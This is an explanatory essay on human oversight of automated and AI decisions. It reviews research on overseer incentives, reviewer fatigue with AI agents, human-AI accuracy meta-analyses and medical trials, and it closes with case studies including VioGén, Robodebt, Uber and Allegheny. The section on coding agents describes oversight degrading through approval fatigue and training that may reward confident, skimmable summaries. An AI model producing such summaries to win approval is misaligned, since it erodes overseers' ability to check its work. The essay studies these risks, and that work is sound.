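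The order from easy to hard doesn't hold everywhere. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had to take over with very little time to understand what had happened, whereas a radiologist checking for errors may be able to go back over a scan. But it matters which of the three an organisation is aiming for. Evidence that people and machines rarely achieve synergy, for example, would not show that people can't take over from a machine that has stopped.

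### Planning for bad overseers

One of the four conditions is that the overseer means well. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, instead designs oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that people can trust a government partly because its rules assume that officials may go wrong. Officials face regular elections, courts can review what they do, and a jury has twelve members in case some are corrupt.

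Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence the original decision, such as the loan officer, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals body. Both kinds may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public institutions:

- justification, which means giving reasons for using the system and evidence that its overseers can do their job;
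- periodical mandates, so that auditors rotate and don't come to depend on repeat business from the companies they audit;
- collective decisions, because one person may be biased or corrupt;
- limited competence of institutions, so that no oversight body can expand its power unchecked;
- justiciability and accountability, so that people can appeal or go to court when oversight fails;
- transparency about whether a person is really involved, whether overseers themselves rely on AI, and how well they perform.

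At the fourth bank, a second officer with no bonus at stake might have approved the nurse's loan, and an appeal would have given her another chance. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), several industry professionals said that overseers' incentives may favour business interests over ethical concerns. The AI Act does little about such pressures. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

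Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but leaves them with less experience. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches may guard against bad motives, but two people are usually too few for their individual errors to cancel out. Laux would add a third person if the aim is better judgement, though groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. The case for the principles is based on political theory, and Laux does not test them on overseers.

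Formal checks also leave out the help that colleagues give each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that professional expertise depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people whom decisions affect. An AI system that seems certain may discourage its users from asking a colleague for advice. A loan officer who has never seen an agency contract might learn more about the nurse's income from a colleague than from a better explanation of her score.

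### When the job wears down the overseer

A capable overseer can become less capable over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents cause this decline, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses a coding agent wants a working program, but also has to approve the agent's steps, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and code faster than a person can properly review them. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to what they are approving, and users take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, trust that an agent will do what its plan says, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

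Like the operators Bainbridge described, users lose practice at the work they hand over. Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems, and tired users approve quickly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make later users less careful.

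This feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper reports no case in which it was measured. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of ability includes users' own reports and studies of people who use AI for their own work. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This evidence suggests that using agents could erode the skills an overseer needs, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens or whether supervising an agent has the same effect as using one.

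Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but say these cannot eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

The proposed supports fall into six groups, including strategic friction and decision design. Strategic friction makes people think before they approve something. For example, a recruiter might record a view of the borderline applicants before seeing which ones the agent recommends rejecting. Decision design saves the recruiter's attention for the choices that need it. The agent could search and draft letters without asking permission, software could check names and dates, and the recruiter could review all the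 letters together before any went out.

The employer has to provide most of the rest. Training would include regular practice at ranking applicants without AI. Workload and scheduling measures include breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts. Role design means choosing overseers with the right expertise, keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it, and dropping targets that reward speed. Behavioural monitoring means checking for signs of declining attention, such as shorter reviews or missed seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases). Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Monitoring may also distort behaviour, because a recruiter who knows that short reviews look bad can leave each file open for longer.

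Breaks, rotation and audits can help even when overseers don't notice their own decline. Passi and Singh (2026) also argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than a human in the loop. Singh says oversight should not fall on individual users, and institutions need to provide training, audit rights and real authority to pause or redirect an agent.

### Whether anyone can afford it

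A list of conditions doesn't show that an employer can meet them at a reasonable cost. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and influence but leave open how much is enough. Whenever an overseer fails, someone can say a condition wasn't met, so the definition alone can't show that oversight works anywhere.

Meeting the conditions could also be expensive. If our recruiter spent ten minutes on each of the 400 applicants, one vacancy would take about 67 hours, or nine and a half working days. A second reviewer would double that, and training and practice without the tool would add more. The employer bought the tool to avoid this work, and a competitor that skips it saves money. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools begin, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

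Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight is sometimes infeasible. People may be unable to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time, and such systems may need built-in limits before deployment. The researchers leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't possible.

Even so, it helps to learn this before a system goes into use. A bank that can't give its officers the payslips knows that their review won't protect the nurse. It can then correct how the tool treats gaps between contracts, restrict the tool to simpler cases or decide not to use it. On this argument, an organisation can afford a system only if it can also pay for competent review.

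Designers can also lower the cost of oversight by sending people only the cases that need them. In one method, conformal prediction, software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

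The EDPS also says it is often impractical to review every decision, and discusses checking a sample instead. But sampling reveals mistakes only after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample get no review. Filtering for doubtful cases allows review before decisions take effect, but only for the cases the filter selects. If a filter picked out 60 doubtful applicants, our recruiter could spend seven minutes on each in one working day. The other 340 would go unreviewed, even if the filter had missed mistakes among them.

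## The cases for removing the reviewer and for keeping one as a right

Sending doubtful cases to a person reduces mistakes only if that person does better on them than the software. Some researchers and doctors argue that when an AI system is more accurate than the person overseeing it, letting that person override it makes the results worse. Some legal scholars hold that anyone facing a serious decision has a right to a human hearing, even if the hearing doesn't make the decision more accurate.

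### What happens when a person has the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured performance on a task by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

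The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a difference that is small by convention. On these averages, an employer who insists on having a recruiter should provide the tool, but one willing to let the tool decide might do better without the recruiter.

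Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they added more mistakes than they corrected. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

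The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results this gain could be chance. Reviewing is usually the first type of task, because the reviewer accepts or rejects an existing answer.

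Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across studies.

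In both analyses, the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from the first analysis and attributes its pessimistic result to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. Participants who never find out which answers were right have little chance to learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

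### Doctors and diagnostic AI

The argument for removing the person has gone furthest in medicine. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the journal JAMA in August 2026 by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that doctors who step in to correct it are likely to make its performance worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their reasons are that experts tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors lose skills they hand over to AI. One of the co-authors runs a health AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

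The essay draws on Vaccaro's first analysis and on a review of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. They found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the teams did not outperform the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the review, reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other.

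Two trials that used the same written cases show how much the way doctors work with AI can affect their scores. In the first, from 2024, doctors scored 76.3% with ChatGPT Plus and 73.7% without it, while the chatbot alone scored over 92%, according to UVA Health's *Surprise findings about how AI affects doctors' diagnoses*. In the second, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to set its own analysis beside the clinician's, point out where they disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they saw its opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the clinicians who used it.

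The better design seems to have closed most of the gap, although the clinicians in the second trial were also more used to AI. Clinicians working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone. Among the clinicians who gave their own answer first, consulting the AI raised the score for final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI was also less independent than a second opinion should be. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been shown them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

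*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of clinicians working with language models. In the trials that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with the model did not always outperform it. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Doctors can know things that a more accurate AI misses. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians. But when the AI failed, humans often had the right answer, and groups that mixed humans and AI were the most accurate. The researchers simulated these groups by combining diagnoses, so no doctor checked the AI's answer and decided whether to overrule it. A hospital might therefore get more from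 its doctors by combining their independent diagnoses with the AI's than by letting them overrule it.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Most of these studies used prepared cases. The clinicians in Everett's trial received the patient's history, examination findings and test results in writing, whereas a doctor on a ward has to gather them and may gather the wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and rarely measured what happened to patients. Emanuel and co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with atypical features.

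We also can't learn much from a set of prepared cases about what happens when the system breaks. Suppose our recruiter's ranking tool is normally right about 95% of applicants, and the recruiter's overrides reduce that to 93%. After a faulty update, the tool is right about only 40%, and the recruiter, who can see that something is wrong, brings it back up to 80%. Review then lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on a normal day and raises it by 40 on a faulty one. Keeping the recruiter therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if the tool is faulty on more than about one day in 21.

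But the number of bad days depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. A fault that people reading the files would catch in an afternoon could last for months without them. Somebody could notice it without reviewing every case. A technician could track the scores each day, and experienced staff could assess a random sample without seeing the tool's answers. The employer would still need people with enough recent practice to tell a right answer from a wrong one. This is especially hard in hiring, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

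The case for removing reviewers is therefore strongest for frequent, routine decisions where an organisation has measured how well the AI performs alone in the organisation's own setting and can keep checking the results. Few studies so far come close to meeting these conditions. Even where they are met, a supervisor is still needed, and the supervisor's job becomes more important once the reviewer is removed.

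### A judge who could be in the dock

Asked about the JAMA essay in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association said that doctors "have to be in the loop" because "we're talking about the delivery of health care to people". His reason doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate. Legal scholars have developed the same idea more fully for courts.

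Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should be people who could one day be judged in the same way. A juror reaches a verdict knowing that he or she could later be a defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see this kind of judgement as a form of self-rule. No AI system can stand trial, so its verdicts would lack this quality however accurate they were, and on their view the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until it has AI defendants.

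Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that being able to imagine oneself in the other person's place makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept themselves, legislators could limit the punishments an AI judge may impose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not accept this, because they hold that some areas must keep human judges even if machines produce better results. Their argument is most convincing for criminal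 trials, their main example, and harder to extend to decisions about loans or job applications, which few people would describe as exercises of self-rule.

### Huq's objections

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human decide, focusing on American government decisions such as those about benefits and bail. The hardest case for Huq's position is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman wrongly denied housing assistance after an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

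Huq replies that a legal system has to count all its mistakes, including those that human review adds. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk predictions less accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and almost doubled in some districts. This is weaker evidence than the probation studies, because sentences can't be checked against a correct answer and some of the variation could have been deserved.

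Huq also does not accept that a human decision always respects a person's dignity more than a machine's does. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger look over their failings and rank them in a few minutes, and might prefer an impersonal machine. Officials grant mercy at their discretion, so nobody can claim it as a right. They also make many decisions without giving reasons, as the Supreme Court does when it declines to hear an appeal.

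Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. Huq would still exclude machines from morally charged judgements and from decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict, and so may not be far from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson on criminal verdicts. They disagree mainly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

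Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, assesses the right in Article 22 of the GDPR against its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl wants the law to protect human agency in other ways, with or without a human in the loop. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue against replacing flawed human decisions with machine ones, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

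### Five minutes with a referee

A right to a human decision is worth little if the human can't decide anything. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If they disagree, they have to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy.

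If the drafts were excellent, this arrangement could satisfy someone who cares only about accuracy. It would still fall short under Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument. A referee could one day be unemployed too, but has little chance to imagine the claimant's position in five minutes with a draft, and cannot show mercy without the power to change the result. Conversely, a referee with a whole morning and full authority might listen carefully and still confirm a wrong refusal, leaving the claimant with a human hearing but the same error.

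Reviewing decisions only on appeal leaves more time for a proper hearing. If 20 of our recruiter's 370 rejected applicants appealed, the recruiter could spend 21 minutes on each appeal in one working day, instead of about a minute on every applicant. Applicants could also supply facts that the tool never had. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves.

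Huq doubts that even this would reduce mistakes, because the people who appeal may have the most money or education rather than the best cases. Suppose 30 of the 370 rejections were wrong, and the recruiter reverses 80% of the wrong rejections that are appealed and 20% of the right ones. If half of the 20 appellants have good cases, the recruiter corrects 8 mistakes and adds 2, while 20 wrongly rejected applicants never appeal. If only two have good cases, the recruiter corrects one or two mistakes and adds three or four, and 28 wrongly rejected applicants never appeal.

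Huq also notes that a hearing can't help where the law fixes in advance which facts count, and that correcting a tool that lacks important data helps everyone. But a good tool can produce a wrong result from a faulty record, as in Taylor's case, and someone in that position needs a remedy before the next audit. Appeals can also reveal systemic faults, as Huq accepts.

Appeal therefore seems a better way to give people a hearing than a hurried review of every case, provided that people learn of the decision, can challenge it easily and can still get what they were refused. It is a poor substitute for review when the harm is immediate, as when police detain someone after a false face match.

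### Where the facts matter

All these positions depend on what reviewers do in practice. The record of public agencies and companies can show whether a person whom the law requires to be involved actually makes the decision or just signs it. The accuracy argument depends on how often reviewers notice the system's mistakes and how often they overturn answers that were right. Whether a minute or five minutes is enough depends on how many cases and alarms one person can handle. Reviewers with plenty of time and authority will still fail if their screens don't show what they need to see or they can't reach the controls. The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their first analysis, but larger gains over people working alone in their second.

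## How required review has worked in public agencies and companies

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles, according to early labour ministry figures that the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon published.

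### Polish clerks and the profile

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in profile II could ask for training or a subsidised job, for example, while most programmes were closed to people in profile III. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people had no right to appeal, so they depended on the clerk to correct a mistake.

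The clerk met the person and could learn things that the software didn't use, but the interview form accepted only fixed answers, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the person's profile, according to GISWatch, a review of internet policy and rights.

Clerks had little time to examine what produced the total. The OECD's *Capacity assessment of the public employment services* reports an average of 863 clients per career counsellor in 2014. If a counsellor works about 1,500 hours a year, that leaves about an hour and three quarters per client for everything, including the interview. Career counsellors were only one group of staff, so the figure is only a rough indication of clerks' workload. Panoptykon attributed the rarity of overrides to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief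 that the computer was objective.

The policy also discouraged overrides. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* says supporters presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country, after critics complained that staff had too much discretion and favoured more skilled jobseekers. A clerk who changed a profile was using the discretion that the government wanted to reduce. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of individual minds and neglected the influence of policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

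Clerks probably had many errors to correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. The government eventually withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. The ruling rested on procedural grounds related to data protection, not on clerks' failure to correct the system.

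### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer takes the woman's statement and fills in a form, which had 35 risk indicators in the version described in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which officers can raise but not lower. The police must then provide the protection set for that level.

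Police rarely raise the score. A 2014 doctoral thesis reported that they keep it in 95% of cases. People often credit this figure to Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, but Eticas had no access to the ministry's data and took the figure from the thesis. Ten years later, officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces. The figure is therefore plausible for both periods.

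Officers know more about the case than most reviewers do. Under the current rules, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June 2025, officers should check the woman's account against other sources, such as the man, witnesses, relatives and documents. They must complete an assessment before she leaves the police station, and have up to 72 hours to revise it before the final version goes to the judge. They may raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't cover.

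Raising a woman's risk level creates more work for police, however. If there are no new incidents, they must usually reassess a woman at medium risk within 30 days, at high risk within 7 days and at extreme risk within 72 hours. According to Eticas, the designers set the thresholds partly based on how much protection police had the resources to provide, so an officer who raises a score uses resources that the thresholds were meant to ration. Eticas also cites a report that officers relied more on the scores when the pandemic increased their workload, but it had no data on how this affected the women. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* adds that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it follow the software blindly.

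Accepting a low score can have fatal consequences. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the score, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The New York Times also looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom had been rated as negligible or low risk.

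Officers' own judgement can also be at fault. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low and the officers recorded, without making further enquiries, that they saw no appreciable risk. In September 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for protecting her inadequately. The rules Eticas describes would not allow officers to lower a score in this way.

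### What a low override rate can show

An override rate of 5% may mean that reviewers are waving decisions through, or that the system is usually right. The rate combines two things: the mistakes that reviewers correct and the right answers that they wrongly change. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases,

override rate = catch rate × *e* + false override rate × (1 − *e*).

An override rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer performs without an estimate of the system's errors. A perfect reviewer corrects every mistake and never changes a right answer, so if a tool is wrong in 4% of cases, that reviewer overrides it in those cases and agrees with it in the other 96%. Two reviewers can also override equally often while one corrects far more mistakes than the other.

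Frequent agreement with VioGén's scores is partly to be expected. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a review by legal scholars and statisticians, found that the great majority of women with low scores were not attacked again. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of the women at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. These cases don't prove that the scores were wrong, because some harm is expected even when the risk is low.

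Martínez Garay also found that many high scores were not followed by an attack. Police protection may have prevented some attacks, but the system is also set to give many false alarms so that it misses fewer women in danger. Officers can't lower a score they think is too high, and the statistics count them as agreeing with it.

Override rates may also miss some of the reviewers' disagreement, and with it some of their influence on the result, whether or not that influence improves it. The officer who reviews a VioGén score has usually filled in the form behind it. If the score looks too low, the officer can change a doubtful answer and get a higher score without an override. The Polish clerks filled in their forms too.

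The Polish figure is still hard to reconcile with careful review. If the algorithm put just one person in twenty in the wrong profile, the clerks, who changed 0.58% of profiles, would have left at least 88% of the mistakes in place even if every change was correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues do not give an error rate, but their criticisms of the data and the formula suggest that one in twenty is a cautious guess.

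### Robodebt and the missing reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took most of the checking away from staff. The welfare agency had long compared the income that people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could ask employers for details. Robodebt largely replaced this work with letters asking people to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the agency spread their annual income evenly over the year and used that average to calculate a debt.

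Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging their A$13,000 income over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, which makes it look as if they earned money while unemployed and the agency overpaid them. Anyone who checked the payslips would have seen the error.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from over 400,000 people.

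Robodebt has no meaningful override rate because, in most of the automated cases, no officer reviewed the debt before the agency claimed it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to warn that debts were wrong. In March of that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt, but he could set aside only the debt in the appeal before him. The department did not challenge the ruling in court and kept using averages for more than two years afterwards. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, which gave officials a strong reason not to examine the method closely.

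The scheme had too few reviewers to show much about how well they perform. It gives stronger evidence that a correct decision on appeal may help only the person who appealed. An agency also needs someone who can stop the system when an appeal reveals a fault that affects everyone.

### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's software flagged several drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, arguing that a machine had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team investigated the software's fraud signals, and that two members had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as real human involvement.

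The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and had not given the drivers a proper chance to explain themselves first. The court was not persuaded that the employees' part was much more than "a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gave the drivers a right to information about how Uber had made those decisions. In a companion case, the court also treated Uber's ride allocation and fare calculation as automated decisions.

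On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than most of what the AI Act requires, since the Act requires two people only for biometric identification. The ruling suggests that a second person's approval adds little if the company can't say what either person looked at. But the court decided the case on what Uber could prove, so the ruling doesn't establish that the team approved every fraud signal. Uber would have had a better defence if it had produced records of the signals the team rejected, with the reasons.

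### Recruiters who look mainly at the top

The ICO found a similar gap between procedure and practice in recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations* dates the report to 31 March 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says its work was not an audit or an investigation. The ICO did not examine what happened to applicants, so the report identifies only possible harms.

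Most of the employers thought their hiring tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. In its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says the evidence indicated that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates who ranked near the bottom.

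In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager sees a red, amber or green rating for each candidate and can open the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has the information and the power to override the ratings.

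The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person 833 hours, or 119 seven-hour working days. The company gives eligible applicants a personality assessment, which it believes helps recruiters judge people without relevant experience fairly. Across the employers it spoke to, the ICO saw a tension between using such tools to hire efficiently and having a person really involved in every decision, especially rejections.

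Because these employers believed a person was deciding, they lacked the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. But candidates could hardly challenge an automated decision that the employer hadn't told them about.

A sample of about thirty volunteers doesn't show how common this is across the country. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may be more confident about their practices than those who refuse, so practices elsewhere could be worse. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Although Zinc sells to recruiters, its figure suggests that some employers don't even claim to have a reviewer.

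### Whose interests the reviewer protects

More time wouldn't help a reviewer who has other priorities. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the experiment with 1,400 professionals that the EDPS describes. The participants, who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The system was either a generic one that discriminated or one that its developers had programmed to be fair.

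Participants followed the generic and fair systems equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices reintroduced some bias that the system had avoided.

In interviews after the experiment, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override. Nobody's job depended on the result. The pressure to put the company first is probably stronger at work, where a manager may judge a recruiter by how quickly they fill a vacancy or a loan officer by how many customers default.

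The participants may have cared about discrimination and still produced this result. A reviewer who sees a man recommended over a woman can't tell from that one case whether the system is unfair, because the man may have been the better candidate. Discrimination becomes clear only over many decisions. Telling reviewers to care more about fairness may therefore achieve little unless somebody also shows them how the system treats different groups.

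Reviewers may also avoid overriding a system to protect themselves. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct. They can blame the system for a bad recommendation they followed, but have to take the blame alone for overriding a good one. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS gives no override rate, and we can't tell how often officers should have disagreed.

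Reviewers sometimes have expertise but no authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Screeners who doubted the wrong scores

The best counter-evidence comes from a software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. It scores most reports from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screen marks the investigation as "mandatory". Screeners can still decide against it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

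Some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of the real information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. The study used about 11,800 reports from before and after the county adopted the tool, excluding cases that the county had to investigate by law. Green acknowledges this study as contrary evidence when arguing that people can't do what oversight policies expect of them.

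Screeners sent 66% of the reports marked as mandatory for investigation to be investigated, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at recognising scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had noticed real danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

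The screeners used the tool's score to choose between cases, but not as the only reason for a decision. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have counted as mandatory on the recalculated scores. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for this. Screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contact with child welfare services as zero, the screener could still find the correct history. Screeners also had time to look, and had learned to judge these records before they had a score. They needed a supervisor's agreement to override a mandatory flag, but they often did so.

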